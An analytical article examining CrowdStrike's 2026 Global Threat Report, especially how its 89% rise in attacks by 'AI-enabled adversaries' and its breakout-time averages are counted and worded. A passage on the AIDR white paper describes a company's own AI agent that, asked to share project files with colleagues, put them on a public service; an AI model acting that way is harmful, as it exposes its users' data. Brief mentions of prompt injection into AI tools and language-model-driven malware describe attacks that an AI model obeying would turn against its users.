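# CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report and its finding of an 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries

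## What the report is and where its data come from

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* is a 58-page account of the cyberattacks that the company's analysts saw during 2025. CrowdStrike, an American security software company, published it on 24 February 2026 as the latest in a yearly series. Its subtitle is *Year of the Evasive Adversary*. Most of the text concerns attackers who get in with stolen passwords and trusted software, but the first number in the foreword is about AI.

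"Adversary" is CrowdStrike's word for a hacking group that it tracks under a name of its own. The main claims are these:

- Attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", a label for groups known to have used AI in their operations, rose 89% over 2024.
- In eCrime, meaning hacking done for money, the average breakout time fell to 29 minutes. That is the time between an attacker's first access and the first move to another machine.
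- Malware-free detections made up 82% of all detections, up from 51% in 2020.
- Attackers exploited 42% more zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws they use before anyone has publicly disclosed them) than in 2024.
- Activity by groups linked to China rose 38%, and by 85% against logistics companies.
- Intrusions by attackers who knew how to work in cloud services rose 37%. Among state-linked groups the rise was 266%.
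- North Korean hackers stole cryptocurrency worth $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the largest single theft on record.

In a press release the same day, CrowdStrike (2026) gave equal prominence to another finding, that attackers had injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations.

The list mixes growth rates, a share, an average and a tally. For nearly all the percentages, CrowdStrike does not give the numbers underneath.

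### One intrusion, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper at a furniture importer gets a call from a man who says he is from the IT desk. He talks her into opening a remote-support session, which gives him control of her laptop. This is first access, the start of the intrusion (any unauthorized access to an organization's systems).

The attacker finds an administrator's password in a spreadsheet and uses it at 10:40 to log in to the file server. Moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same organization is called lateral movement, and the breakout time here is 40 minutes. By noon he has copied the customer files to an online storage account, a step called exfiltration. A criminal might then encrypt the server and demand a ransom, while a spy would more likely leave everything as it was and come back next month.

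A small program on the bookkeeper's laptop has been recording which programs started, which accounts logged in and which outside addresses the machine contacted. It sends these records, called telemetry, to the security company that made it. If an automatic rule or a human analyst flags that the laptop is suddenly listing every account in the firm, that is a detection. The company cannot count a theft that goes undetected.

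### How CrowdStrike collects its data

CrowdStrike's version of that small program is the Falcon sensor, which customers install on laptops, servers and cloud machines. CrowdStrike's *2020 Global Threat Report* already put the volume of telemetry at more than 3 trillion events a week, from 176 countries.

CrowdStrike's Counter Adversary Operations unit, which combines two teams, turns this data into findings. The intelligence team identifies hacking groups and tracks their activity. The OverWatch team uses what the intelligence team has learned about a group's habits to search customers' telemetry for signs of it, without waiting for an alert. The research also draws on cases from CrowdStrike Services, a separate arm that investigates and cleans up after breaches. Sources outside the customer base include malware samples, underground forums and social media, according to CrowdStrike's 2022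 blog post *Naming Adversaries and Why It Matters to Your Security Team*.

CrowdStrike is very well placed to watch intrusions because it can follow one group's commands across many victims, which few organizations outside government can do. But it collects the data while protecting paying customers, so they are not a designed sample of the world's cyberattacks. The company also sells the AI defences that it recommends in the report.

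### How a group gets its name

CrowdStrike gives adversary groups two-part names. The second part indicates a country or a motive: BEAR for Russia, PANDA for China, CHOLLIMA for North Korea, KITTEN for Iran, SPIDER for criminals and JACKAL for activists. The first part identifies the group and often hints at its targets or tools. CrowdStrike's *Naming Names*, a defence of the practice, gives the example of OPERATOR PANDA, a Chinese state group that targets telecommunications companies.

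CrowdStrike's analysts start with an "activity cluster", a set of incidents that share techniques, tools or infrastructure. For a suspected state group, they also judge whose political interests the activity serves. For criminals, they have to allow for many gangs renting the same services and using the same public tools. Several teams then review the case before CrowdStrike names the cluster as an adversary. CrowdStrike also checks another organization's attribution before adopting it. When its chief executive, George Kurtz, testified to the US Senate in 2021 about the breach of the software maker SolarWinds, he spoke of a cluster called StellarParticle and did not name Russia.

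CrowdStrike named 24 new adversaries in 2025, bringing its total to 281, and was tracking another 150 clusters and emerging groups. The total was 131 in the 2020 edition, passed 180 by 2022, and exceeded 290 by August 2026, when CrowdStrike (2026) released its *2026 Threat Hunting Report*. CrowdStrike reads the growth as a sign of a larger and more complex threat. That probably explains part of it, but the total also depends on how many analysts are working and how much they can see, since a group can be active well before anyone has enough evidence to name it.

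Other security companies have their own names for many of the same groups. Google's Mandiant uses numbers, such as APT28, and Microsoft uses weather terms, such as Salt Typhoon. In June 2025 CrowdStrike (2025) announced a project with Microsoft to match up the names. The names differ because each company sees the telemetry of its own products. As CrowdStrike put it when explaining the project, researchers often see different parts of one puzzle, or different puzzles altogether. Any CrowdStrike figure for attacks by a named set of groups therefore covers only the attacks that CrowdStrike both saw and managed to attribute.

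### What "malware-free" means

The furniture importer's intruder used a support tool, a real password and an ordinary storage service, and never installed a virus. The report describes a similar real case. The group CHATTY SPIDER persuaded an employee of a US law firm to grant access through Microsoft's Quick Assist, then tried to move files out with the transfer program WinSCP. When the firewall blocked that, the group tried Google Drive. Antivirus software that looks for known bad files finds little in such an attack.

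CrowdStrike does not define "malware-free" in the 2026 edition. In 2020, it defined an attack as malware-free if its initial tactic did not write a file, or part of one, to disk. Read literally, that definition considers only the initial tactic, so it includes an attack that starts with a stolen password and ends with ransomware on every server.

The share has gone up every year in the 2026 edition's series, from 51% in 2020 through 62%, 71%, 75% and 79% to 82% in 2025. The direction is believable. The early points are shakier than they look:

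- In the 2020 edition, 51% was the figure for 2019 and 40% the figure for 2018, and a CrowdStrike press release from that year has the same dates. In CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2025) the 40% has moved to 2019 and the 51% to 2020. It looks as though somebody relabelled the points by a year, in which case the rise to 82% took six years and not five.
- The 62% for 2021 started out as a figure for the fourth quarter alone, according to a CrowdStrike press release. A year later CrowdStrike was using it for the whole of 2021.
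- The early figures were shares of attacks. The current ones are shares of detections, and one attack can set off several detections.

The malware-free share of detections can also rise without any fall in malware detections. Suppose CrowdStrike had made 100 detections in the first year, 49 with malware and 51 without. If malware detections stayed at 49 and the others grew to 223, the malware-free share would reach 82%. The share would rise if attackers gave up malware, but also if analysts got better at spotting people who misuse real accounts. CrowdStrike noted in 2020 that finding malware-free attacks generally requires behavioural detection and human hunting, and it has been selling more of both.

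### What CrowdStrike cannot see

The importer's intrusion reaches CrowdStrike's data through the sensor only if the importer is a customer, at least one of the machines involved has a sensor, and a rule or a person detects the intrusion. Each condition excludes some intrusions from that data.

The report's data mostly exclude organizations that buy security products from a competitor or buy none. A small town's water office and a multinational bank face different attackers, and CrowdStrike does not publish how its customers compare with organizations in general.

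Attackers look for machines without sensors, which makes these gaps in coverage a bigger problem. CrowdStrike calls a system "unmanaged" if it has no such sensor or other security tool. Firewalls, VPN appliances, employees' own devices and contractors' computers are often unmanaged. In one mid-2025 case, the criminal group SCATTERED SPIDER spent three hours inside a company and copied its database of accounts and password data, touching only one managed machine. CrowdStrike writes that limited visibility kept it from determining exactly how another group, HOLLOW PANDA, broke in through VPN appliances. If attackers are shifting towards such devices, a count based on sensors will tend to be too low for the most careful of them.

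Attacks also go uncounted until someone notices them, and they may then be counted in a later year. The Chinese group WARP PANDA, for example, kept its access to one victim for 22 months, from October 2023 to mid-2025.

These blind spots also affect growth rates, because their size changes. If a security company has 1,000 customers with 100 intrusions among them, and the next year 1,300 customers with 130 intrusions, it can truthfully report a 30% rise although no customer's risk has changed. More hunting can also raise the count when risk hasn't changed. CrowdStrike credits the increase in identified cloud activity to attackers' efforts "alongside CrowdStrike OverWatch's cloud hunting efforts". The company also extended OverWatch's hunting to data from other makers' products. Readers can't work out from what it has published how much of the 37% rise in cloud intrusions comes from more hunting.

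CrowdStrike's counting rules can also change. Its other annual publication, the *Threat Hunting Report*, used to count only intrusions in which a person was typing commands. The August 2026 edition also includes automated attacks, as SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reported. Intrusions rose about 4% in that edition, after 27% the year before, but the two rates do not measure the same thing. CrowdStrike announced that change, but it does not say whether the *Global Threat Report* used the same rules for 2025 as for 2024.

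### What CrowdStrike has not published

The 2020 edition had a short, partly promotional methodology page that listed the intelligence team, OverWatch, the telemetry database and the incident responders as sources. The 2026 edition has no such page. The closest equivalent is a line at the bottom of the report's download page (CrowdStrike, 2026), which gives the source as the unit's "proprietary threat intelligence gathered in 2025".

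CrowdStrike leaves out basic figures, including the number of customers and sensors in either year, the number of attacks behind the 89%, and a full list of the groups it counted as AI-enabled. It also does not say how many intrusions went into the average breakout time, how many detections the 82% is based on, or how many zero-days there were beyond "dozens". It does give a few base numbers. For example, it observed 198 intrusions by the ransomware group PUNK SPIDER, up 134%, which puts the 2024 figure at about 85. With numbers like that for every claim, and a count of customers, a reader could tell how much of an increase came from more attacks and how much from CrowdStrike having more customers. Without them, the percentages describe what CrowdStrike saw, and readers can only guess how far they apply to anyone else.

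### Why the exact wording matters

Readers have little to check the figures against, so they have to rely more on CrowdStrike's wording, which differs between its own documents. In the clearest case, the report gives 42% as the year-over-year increase in the number of zero-day vulnerabilities exploited before public disclosure, but the press release gives it as the share of vulnerabilities exploited before disclosure.

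A rise from 50 zero-days to 71 is a 42% increase, but it doesn't measure what share of all vulnerabilities attackers exploit before disclosure. That share is small, because researchers and software makers disclose tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year, while CrowdStrike describes attackers using dozens of zero-days. The report calls the figure an increase every time it appears, as do the download page and the blog post that CrowdStrike (2026) published the same day as the report. The press release is almost certainly wrong, and anyone who relied on it would think that attackers exploit nearly half of all software flaws before disclosure.

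The report itself contains a smaller slip of this kind. The foreword gives 40% as a share of the vulnerabilities that Chinese groups exploited, while the chapter on China gives it as a share of the cases in which they exploited one. A flaw used against twenty companies is one vulnerability but twenty cases. The chapter's version is better to follow because the chapter is more carefully written.

The press release also differs from the report on the AI figure. Its headline gives an 89% rise in "AI-enabled attacks", while the report counts attacks by AI-enabled adversaries. That count can include attacks in which nobody used AI.

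## How CrowdStrike counts attacks by AI-enabled adversaries

On the plainest reading, CrowdStrike took the hacking groups it knows to have used AI in their operations, counted their attacks in 2024 and 2025, and found 89% more in 2025. The introduction to the *Global Threat Report* calls this an increase in "the number of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries", and the three other mentions of the figure use nearly the same wording. CrowdStrike doesn't claim in any of these places that the attackers used AI in every attack, or even in most.

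CrowdStrike also doesn't say how much AI use qualifies a group as AI-enabled. Two of its examples suggest that very little is needed. It lists RENAISSANCE SPIDER, a criminal group, because the group used AI to translate its lures into Ukrainian. It lists FANCY BEAR, a Russian state group, because of LAMEHUG, malware that fetched its commands from a language model. CrowdStrike itself judged that LAMEHUG was no more effective than traditional malware and looked like an experiment. If one experiment is enough, the label applies to any group caught using AI at least once, which will eventually include nearly every active group.

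CrowdStrike has a practical reason to count attacks by the group behind them rather than by whether AI was used. When a criminal asks a chatbot to translate an email or write a script, the conversation happens on the criminal's own machine, and the victim's computers record only the finished email or script. Analysts occasionally find a prompt inside the malware or recognize the over-explained style of machine-written code, but most attacks probably leave no such evidence. Identifying the group behind an intrusion is also hard, but CrowdStrike has been doing it for years. It therefore counted attacks by groups known to use AI, which people have since misdescribed as a count of attacks that used AI.

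### How the wording changed

CrowdStrike's press office was the first to change the wording, to "AI-enabled attacks" in the press release's subheading. The body of the release says that AI-enabled adversaries increased their "operations" by 89%, and later that they increased their "activity" by 89%. Attacks, operations and activity could be three different counts, since a phishing email that the recipient deletes is arguably an attack but not an intrusion. The press release also follows the number directly with a clause about groups using AI for reconnaissance, credential theft and evasion, so a reader would naturally assume that the additional operations used AI.

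*AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026), a story in Infosecurity Magazine, opens by saying that the number of AI-enabled cyberattacks had nearly doubled. The next paragraph uses the narrower wording, with "AI-enabled adversaries" in quotation marks. The opening sentence makes a different claim, about how often attackers used AI, and CrowdStrike published no number for that in February. CrowdStrike's own subheading, however, strayed at least as far from the report as Palmer did.

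Six months later, CrowdStrike revised the sentence again in its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), writing that "AI-enabled adversary activity" rose 89% "as attackers used AI to scale operations". The word "as" suggests that the use of AI caused the rise, but the original count contains no evidence about causes.

### What the chart of four groups counts

The report's chapter on AI has a chart headed "AI threats across the kill chain, 2024 vs. 2025". A kill chain is the sequence of stages in an attack, such as running code on a machine, evading defences and collecting files. The chart lists four groups, how each used AI, and the rise in each group's "number of incidents".

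| Group | AI use noted in the chart | Rise in incidents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOUS CHOLLIMA (North Korea) | Fake personas, and a coding assistant to help hold down a job | 109% |
| PUNK SPIDER (criminal) | AI-generated scripts run during attacks | 134% |
| FANCY BEAR (Russia) | LAMEHUG malware | 16% |
| RENAISSANCE SPIDER (criminal) | Translated lures | 88% |

Other CrowdStrike text supports two of these pairings. In its ransomware chapter, CrowdStrike also reports a 134% increase for PUNK SPIDER. The company writes that FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's activity doubled, or "more than doubled" in the press release, which fits 109%. The pairings for FANCY BEAR and RENAISSANCE SPIDER are likely but less certain because they are based only on the order of the chart's labels.

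The 134% increase in the chart's PUNK SPIDER row probably covers all of the group's intrusions, not just those with AI-generated scripts. The same percentage appears in the ransomware chapter, where it is the growth in the group's total intrusions, which reached 198 in 2025.

The match could be a coincidence only if AI's share of PUNK SPIDER's intrusions stayed constant, so that AI-assisted intrusions grew at exactly the same rate as the total. But CrowdStrike writes that PUNK SPIDER and others "increasingly" use AI-generated scripts. If so, AI-assisted intrusions should have grown faster than the total.

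FANCY BEAR's row supports the same conclusion, whichever percentage belongs to it. The group deployed LAMEHUG in mid-2025, which CrowdStrike describes as the first time it saw FANCY BEAR put language-model prompts into malware. A count of LAMEHUG incidents would therefore have been zero in 2024, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The chart must be counting something broader, most likely all the group's incidents. CrowdStrike doesn't confirm this inference, but it would be surprising if it were wrong.

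PUNK SPIDER is also the only group here whose numbers a reader can work out. Its 198 intrusions were a 134% rise, which implies about 85 in 2024 (198 divided by 2.34) and an increase of about 113. No whole number fits exactly, since a base of 85 gives 133% and a base of 84 gives 136%, so one of the published figures is probably off by one. CrowdStrike describes a few of the AI-generated scripts the gang used but doesn't say how many of the 198 intrusions involved them.

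CrowdStrike's 89% figure appears to combine different kinds of incident, because the chart suggests that it covers both FAMOUS CHOLLIMA and PUNK SPIDER. Much of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's work consists of North Koreans getting remote jobs at Western companies under false names, so an incident may be a single hire of this kind. A PUNK SPIDER incident is a ransomware gang's intrusion into a network.

### How the count can rise without more AI

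A hypothetical gang carries out 100 attacks in 2024, none of them with AI, then recruits new members and carries out 189 in 2025. In one of the 2025 attacks, a member uses a chatbot to translate a phishing email into Danish and accidentally includes the chatbot's offer of further help, which an analyst notices. The gang now counts as an AI-enabled adversary, and attacks by AI-enabled adversaries have risen 89%, even though only one of the 189 attacks used AI.

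The measure can also understate the growth in AI-assisted attacks. If another gang carried out 100 attacks a year, using AI in one of them in 2024 and in all of them in 2025, its contribution to CrowdStrike's count would be the same in both years, even though its AI-assisted attacks had increased a hundredfold.

Critics are right that the 89% doesn't measure AI use, so AI-assisted attacks could have grown by far less or far more. CrowdStrike describes attackers who became more fluent with AI tools throughout 2025. If few of them had used AI much in 2024, the number of AI-assisted attacks may well have grown several-fold from a small base.

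### The missing base number

CrowdStrike's separate executive summary repeats the chart and the sentence about the 89% rise, but it too gives no total for either year and no list of the groups.

The 89% rise could be broad or could come mostly from one ransomware gang, PUNK SPIDER, depending on the total number of attacks. Suppose the AI-enabled groups carried out 200 attacks in 2024. An 89% rise brings the total to 378, and PUNK SPIDER accounts for 113 of the 178 additional attacks. Attacks by all the other groups together rose from 115 to 180, or 57%. If the 2024 total was instead 1,000, the rise is 890, PUNK SPIDER accounts for about an eighth of it, and attacks by the other groups rose by 85%. The published figures are consistent with both totals.

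FAMOUS CHOLLIMA probably affects the count even more. According to CrowdStrike, the group accounted for 55% of all state-linked intrusions and 44% of all intrusions at technology companies in the year to June 2026. That period covers only half of 2025, but a group that large will dominate almost any total that includes it.

If the chart and the 89% figure count the same incidents, attacks by the other AI-enabled groups, taken together, must have grown by less than 89%, because attacks by PUNK SPIDER and FAMOUS CHOLLIMA both grew by more. This is consistent with CrowdStrike's wording, which is only that "most" groups that took up AI increased their attacks.

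### Which groups get the label, and when

The count also depends on when CrowdStrike labeled groups as AI-enabled. It could have made one list of these groups at the end of 2025 and counted their attacks in both years. Or it could have compared attacks by the groups on its 2024 list with attacks by the groups on a longer 2025 list. In that case, the total could rise even if no group attacked more often. For example, if the list grew from ten groups to nineteen and each group made ten attacks a year, the total would rise from 100 to 190.

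CrowdStrike probably used a single list of AI-using groups for both 2024 and 2025. The chart shows a growth rate from 2024 for FANCY BEAR, although the group's best-known use of AI came in mid-2025. The claim that most AI-using groups increased their attacks "compared to 2024" also only makes sense if CrowdStrike followed the same groups in both years.

That is the better method, but busy groups are easier to catch. Each intrusion gives analysts another chance to find a machine-written script, so they are more likely to detect AI use by a group with 200 intrusions than by one with ten, even if both use AI equally often. Groups that were busy in 2025 will also tend to be groups that had grown since 2024.

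This effect can be large. Suppose twenty gangs each carry out 50 attacks in 2024, and all of them use AI to the same modest degree. In 2025, for reasons unrelated to AI, ten gangs grow to 90 attacks each and ten shrink to 10, so the total stays at 1,000. If analysts have a 1% chance of finding a trace of AI in any one attack in 2025, they will on average identify about six of the growing gangs and one of the shrinking ones as AI users. Those seven gangs carried out 350 attacks in 2024 and 550 in 2025. The analysts could truthfully report a 57% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries, even though the total number of attacks hadn't changed and AI hadn't caused the rise.

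Nobody outside CrowdStrike can say how much of the 89% comes from this bias. None of it would if analysts learned of AI use in a way that didn't depend on how active a group is, such as a tip from an AI company about the group's chatbot accounts. For PUNK SPIDER, though, the evidence CrowdStrike describes is scripts from intrusions, so the bias applies.

### No comparison with other groups

CrowdStrike doesn't publish a comparable growth rate for groups not known to use AI, so readers can't tell whether AI use goes with faster growth. It does publish several broader rates, most of them lower than the rate for AI-enabled groups. Activity by China-linked groups rose 38%. Overall intrusions rose 27% in the year to June 2025 and about 4% in the year after that, under wider counting rules. CrowdStrike's index of the criminal economy also tracks ransomware leaks, in which gangs name victims on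 their websites to pressure them. The index's entry for these leaks rose about 35% in 2025, compared with 134% for PUNK SPIDER.

PUNK SPIDER's growth rate is less impressive given that the group was in the comparison because it was the year's most active ransomware group. The most active group in any year is likely to have grown faster than the rest, and that would have been just as true in 2015. In the ransomware chapter, CrowdStrike attributes the success of PUNK SPIDER and two other gangs to skill at exploiting gaps in what security systems can see. PUNK SPIDER, for example, encrypts files over the network from machines that have no security software. That explanation doesn't mention AI, but in the chapter on AI, CrowdStrike judges that moderately resourced groups like PUNK SPIDER "highly likely" benefit most from it. Skill and AI may both have contributed, but the growth rate doesn't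 show how much each did.

CrowdStrike reports that incidents linked to North Korea rose 130% overall, while those linked to FAMOUS CHOLLIMA rose 109%. If CrowdStrike counted incidents the same way for both figures, the combined incidents of the other North Korean groups must have risen by more than 130%. None of those groups is in the chart of AI users, though CrowdStrike may still count some of them as AI-enabled. If it doesn't, incidents linked to North Korean groups without the AI-enabled label rose faster than those linked to FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, which has it.

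Despite these limits, groups that CrowdStrike knows to have used AI were much more active in 2025, at least among its customers. They include the year's most active ransomware gang and a North Korean group that infiltrates companies on a large scale, so AI use had reached groups that do a lot of damage and wasn't confined to amateurs experimenting with it. Companies can use this information about who uses AI to decide which attackers to prepare for, but it doesn't depend on the 89% figure.

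### CrowdStrike's later figures

Since February, CrowdStrike and its executives have given three more numbers about AI and attacks. People quote them alongside the 89% as if they were later results from the same measure.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What CrowdStrike counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 89% rise | Attacks by groups known to have used AI | 2025 against 2024 |
| August | 2.5 times | Detection leads set off by AI agents, against those set off by people | Some part of July 2025 to June 2026 |
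| September | About 26 | "Agentic adversaries" | 30 days |
| December | Almost half | Share of tracked attacks that were AI-assisted | One month |

The August figure is based on detection leads, so it has the least to do with attackers. A detection lead is a signal in customers' telemetry that may deserve a closer look. CrowdStrike says its OverWatch team gets more than 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, which works out to roughly one notification for every 140,000 leads.

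CrowdStrike describes the 2.5-fold difference inconsistently. The *Threat Hunting Report* says leads triggered by AI agents are "now tracking at 2.5x the rate" of leads triggered by humans, which sounds like a comparison of volumes. In the press release, CrowdStrike wrote that they "grew at 2.5x the rate", which compares growth. Suppose leads triggered by humans rose 10%, from 1,000 to 1,100. If leads triggered by agents grew 2.5 times as fast, they rose 25%, perhaps from 100 to 125. If there were 2.5 times as many agent leads as human ones, there would be 2,750.

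The number is much more likely to be a comparison of volumes. On the report's download page, CrowdStrike presents it as a comparison of the two rates, and in a blog post it writes that agents now produce "2.5x more" leads than manual activity. The press release seems to be the one source that differs, as it was with the zero-day figure in February.

CrowdStrike's count of leads from AI agents includes agents that customers run themselves. The *Threat Hunting Report* gives the number straight after the 89%, in a paragraph about adversaries, so a reader could easily assume the agents are all attackers'. But *AIDR*, a CrowdStrike white paper for a product line that monitors AI systems, gives the same figure and illustrates it with a company's own agent. Someone had told the agent to share internal project files with colleagues, and it put them on a public file-sharing service, where anyone could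 read them, without any attacker being involved. The blog post likewise connects the figure to customers' widespread adoption of AI, and to the difficulty of telling malicious activity from "expected AI-driven behavior". CrowdStrike hasn't published how many of the leads came from attackers' agents. It may be very few, given how many companies now have agents working on their machines.

Trade reporters interpreted the figure in incompatible ways. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) treated it as a measure of risky behaviour by agents on company machines and dated it to the first quarter of 2026, which is about right. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) described it as "AI-generated detection leads" and took it as a sign of AI's growing role in threat hunting, as though the defenders' AI had produced the leads. CrowdStrike cites the figure on the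 product page for Charlotte AI, its AI assistant for security teams, to argue that hiring more analysts can't keep up with the volume of alerts. That is a reasonable argument about workload, because analysts also have to check odd behaviour by harmless agents.

In September, Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's intelligence work, gave a count of groups. He said the company had tracked "something like 26 agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). He was speaking at CrowdStrike's own conference, to a video studio that was a paid media partner of the event.

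"Agentic" is presumably narrower than "AI-enabled". It should mean that a group used an AI agent, which can choose and carry out steps by itself, and Meyers's examples fit that. A group that only had a chatbot translate its emails wouldn't qualify. But Meyers didn't define the term, and his count of 26 groups doesn't measure how many attacks they carried out or how many of those involved an agent. CrowdStrike was tracking more than 290 named adversaries at about that time, so 26 would be roughly 9% of them, or less if some of the 26 were among the 150 or so unnamed clusters.

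Strikingly, 30 days produced more such groups than the preceding year. Some of that increase may come from analysts having learned to recognize an agent's activity, but it is hard to believe that all of it does. The remark behind the comparison includes the words "something like" and is too imprecise to show how much.

Of the four figures, only the December one is about AI use in individual attacks, which is what many readers thought the 89% measured. *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, gave the figure in an interview on CNBC's *Mad Money* that aired on 2 December. He said that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted.

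Thoelcke's account doesn't define "AI-assisted" or give the number of attacks. The term could mean that an agent ran the intrusion or that somebody used a chatbot to clean up a phishing email. Most AI use leaves no trace at the victim's end, so it also matters how CrowdStrike identified it. If its analysts counted only attacks in which they found direct evidence of AI use, the true share is higher than Kurtz's figure of almost half. If they counted every attack by a group that uses AI, his figure has the same flaw as the 89%. Kurtz gave the figure while promoting the company's quarterly results, which is a reason to want the definition but not to think the number is invented.

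The 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 can't be combined with the AI-assisted share of almost half of all attacks in late 2026 to show a trend, because the two figures measure different quantities and CrowdStrike has not published an AI-assisted share for 2025. The 89% rise is compatible with either a low or a high share that year. Suppose AI-enabled groups carried out 30% of all the attacks that CrowdStrike saw in 2025. If they used AI in one attack out of ten, AI-assisted attacks were 3% of the total, and that share rose about sixteenfold to reach almost half by late 2026. If they used AI in every attack, the share was already 30% and less than doubled.

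CrowdStrike may already have the data for a yearly count of intrusions in which analysts found evidence of AI. That count, alongside a count of all intrusions, would be more useful than any of the four figures. Its analysts now sort AI-related activity by the categories of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems or attacking with them. The catalogue has entries for obtaining generative AI and for using it to generate malicious commands. So far the company has published only shares of the techniques it logged. In the year to June 2026, 16% were ways of gaining access to an AI model and 8% were ways of sabotaging AI systems or running up their owners' bills. Those shares mix attacks on AI with attacks that use it, and CrowdStrike has not published the total behind them.

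## Breakout time and other measures of attack speed

CrowdStrike's other headline figure, an average breakout time of 29 minutes, comes from timing intrusions. It is more reliable than the 89% figure because it doesn't depend on which groups the company has labelled as AI users, although it is limited to the intrusions CrowdStrike was able to time.

### How CrowdStrike times a breakout

Breakout time is the time between an attacker's first access and first lateral movement, which was 40 minutes at the hypothetical furniture importer. CrowdStrike introduced the measure in its 2018 report as a deadline for defenders. If they respond before the intruder moves beyond the first laptop, they can disconnect it instead of having to find every machine he touched.

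CrowdStrike's *Nowhere to Hide* (2022), a yearly report from its OverWatch team, has the clearest account of which intrusions count. Its average covers hands-on criminal intrusions "where breakout time could be derived". This means CrowdStrike must have seen the intrusion, and its records must show when the attacker got in and when he moved to another system. Intrusions in which the attacker never moved are left out. CrowdStrike still calls the figure "eCrime breakout time", so the same conditions probably apply to the 29 minutes, although the company doesn't repeat them beside the number.

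These conditions exclude many intrusions. In the year to June 2022, CrowdStrike classed 43% of hands-on intrusions as criminal and could not attribute another 38%, partly because OverWatch often stopped intruders before they left much evidence of who they were. Intrusions that never get past the first machine are also excluded, because they have no breakout time.

The records can also start late. If an intruder enters through a VPN appliance that has no sensor, the first event CrowdStrike can time may be the intruder's login to the first laptop that has one. Analysts then have to drop the case or measure from that login, which makes the breakout look faster than it was. As more attackers enter through such devices, the average breakout time could fall even if attackers are no faster.

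Some thefts don't involve a second machine, so they have no breakout time. In a case CrowdStrike described in August 2026, the criminal group SNARKY SPIDER stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. The group steals from online business software, so it may not have moved laterally at all.

### The figures since 2017

CrowdStrike's chart in the 2026 edition starts in 2021. The company has published averages for earlier years too, and they jump around.

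| Period | Average breakout time | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 hour 58 minutes | All |
| 2018 | 4 hours 37 minutes | All (criminals alone: 9 hours 42 minutes) |
| 2019 | 9 hours | All |
| 2020 | 4 hours 28 minutes | Unclear |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | 1 hour 32 minutes | Unclear |
| 2021 | 98 minutes | Criminals |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | Criminals |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | Criminals |
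| 2024 | 48 minutes | Criminals |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | Criminals |

The 2017 figure comes from CrowdStrike's *Why “Breakout Time” Is Critical to Your Security Strategy*. A year later the average had more than doubled. According to SC Media, CrowdStrike said this could be because there were more slow attackers and because more organizations had installed newer security software. The average then almost doubled again, which CrowdStrike attributed to a steep rise in criminal attacks. It saw no major change in the speed of state groups.

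Criminals could move the average that much because they were much slower than state groups. CrowdStrike (2019) published a separate 2018 average for each kind of attacker. Russian state groups took just under 19 minutes, North Korean groups 2 hours 20 minutes, Chinese groups 4 hours, Iranian groups a little over 5 hours, and criminals 9 hours 42 minutes. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how many of the attackers are criminals.

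The next drop is harder to explain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* (2021) gives the average for 2020 as 4 hours 28 minutes, or 268 minutes. In September 2021 CrowdStrike announced an average of 92 minutes, for a period that its *2021 Threat Hunting Report* (2021) dates from July 2020 to June 2021. Both periods include the second half of 2020. If each half-year had the same number of breakouts, the average was at most 184 minutes in late 2020 and therefore at least 352 in early 2020. Attackers would have had to become about twice as fast from one half-year to the next. That may have happened, but CrowdStrike may also have changed how it derived the times. Switching from all attackers to criminals alone wouldn't explain the drop, because criminals had been the slower attackers.

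From 2021 the figures are easier to compare. IT World Canada reported the 98-minute figure with the same conditions that CrowdStrike set out in *Nowhere to Hide*. CrowdStrike published the 84-minute figure twice, first in its mid-year report for the year to June 2022 and then in its *2023 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2023) for the calendar year 2022. The 71% malware-free share for 2022 also appeared first in the mid-year report. Both matches could be coincidences, but CrowdStrike more likely reused the mid-year numbers.

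TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2022) compared the 98 minutes with 277 minutes in 2018 and called it a notable decrease. That comparison understates the change because the 2018 figure covers all attackers, while the later one covers only criminals. Criminals' breakout time fell from 582 minutes to 98, making them nearly six times faster in three years, provided CrowdStrike measured it the same way in both years.

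### What a 65% increase in speed means

A fall from 48 minutes to 29 is a 40% cut in time (29/48 ≈ 0.60) and a 65% increase in speed (48/29 ≈ 1.65). Because the 65% refers to speed, taking 65% off 48 minutes gives the wrong time, about 17 minutes.

CrowdStrike gives the 2025 change in average breakout time as a 65% increase in speed, but the change over the whole series as a cut in time, "roughly a 70% reduction from 2021 to 2025". The comparable cut in time for 2025 is 40%. Readers who compare 65% with 70% could wrongly conclude that nearly all of the change came in 2025. The average fell by more minutes in 2023 (22) than in 2025 (19), but the 2025 cut was the largest in percentage terms, after cuts of 14%, 26% and 23% in the previous three years.

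The average can also fall a long way even if most attackers get no faster. If four of ten 48-minute breakouts shrank to one minute, the mean would fall to (6 × 48 + 4 × 1) / 10, or about 29 minutes, but the median, the middle value, would still be 48.

Mean breakout time can fall because defenders got better. Suppose nine breakouts take 29 minutes each and a tenth takes 219, so the mean is 48. The next year, attackers move at the same speeds, but a threat hunter catches the slow intruder on the first machine. That intrusion drops out of the data, and the mean falls to 29 minutes. This must affect CrowdStrike's figures to some extent, because its hunters have more time to catch a slow intruder than a fast one, but the size of the effect is unknown.

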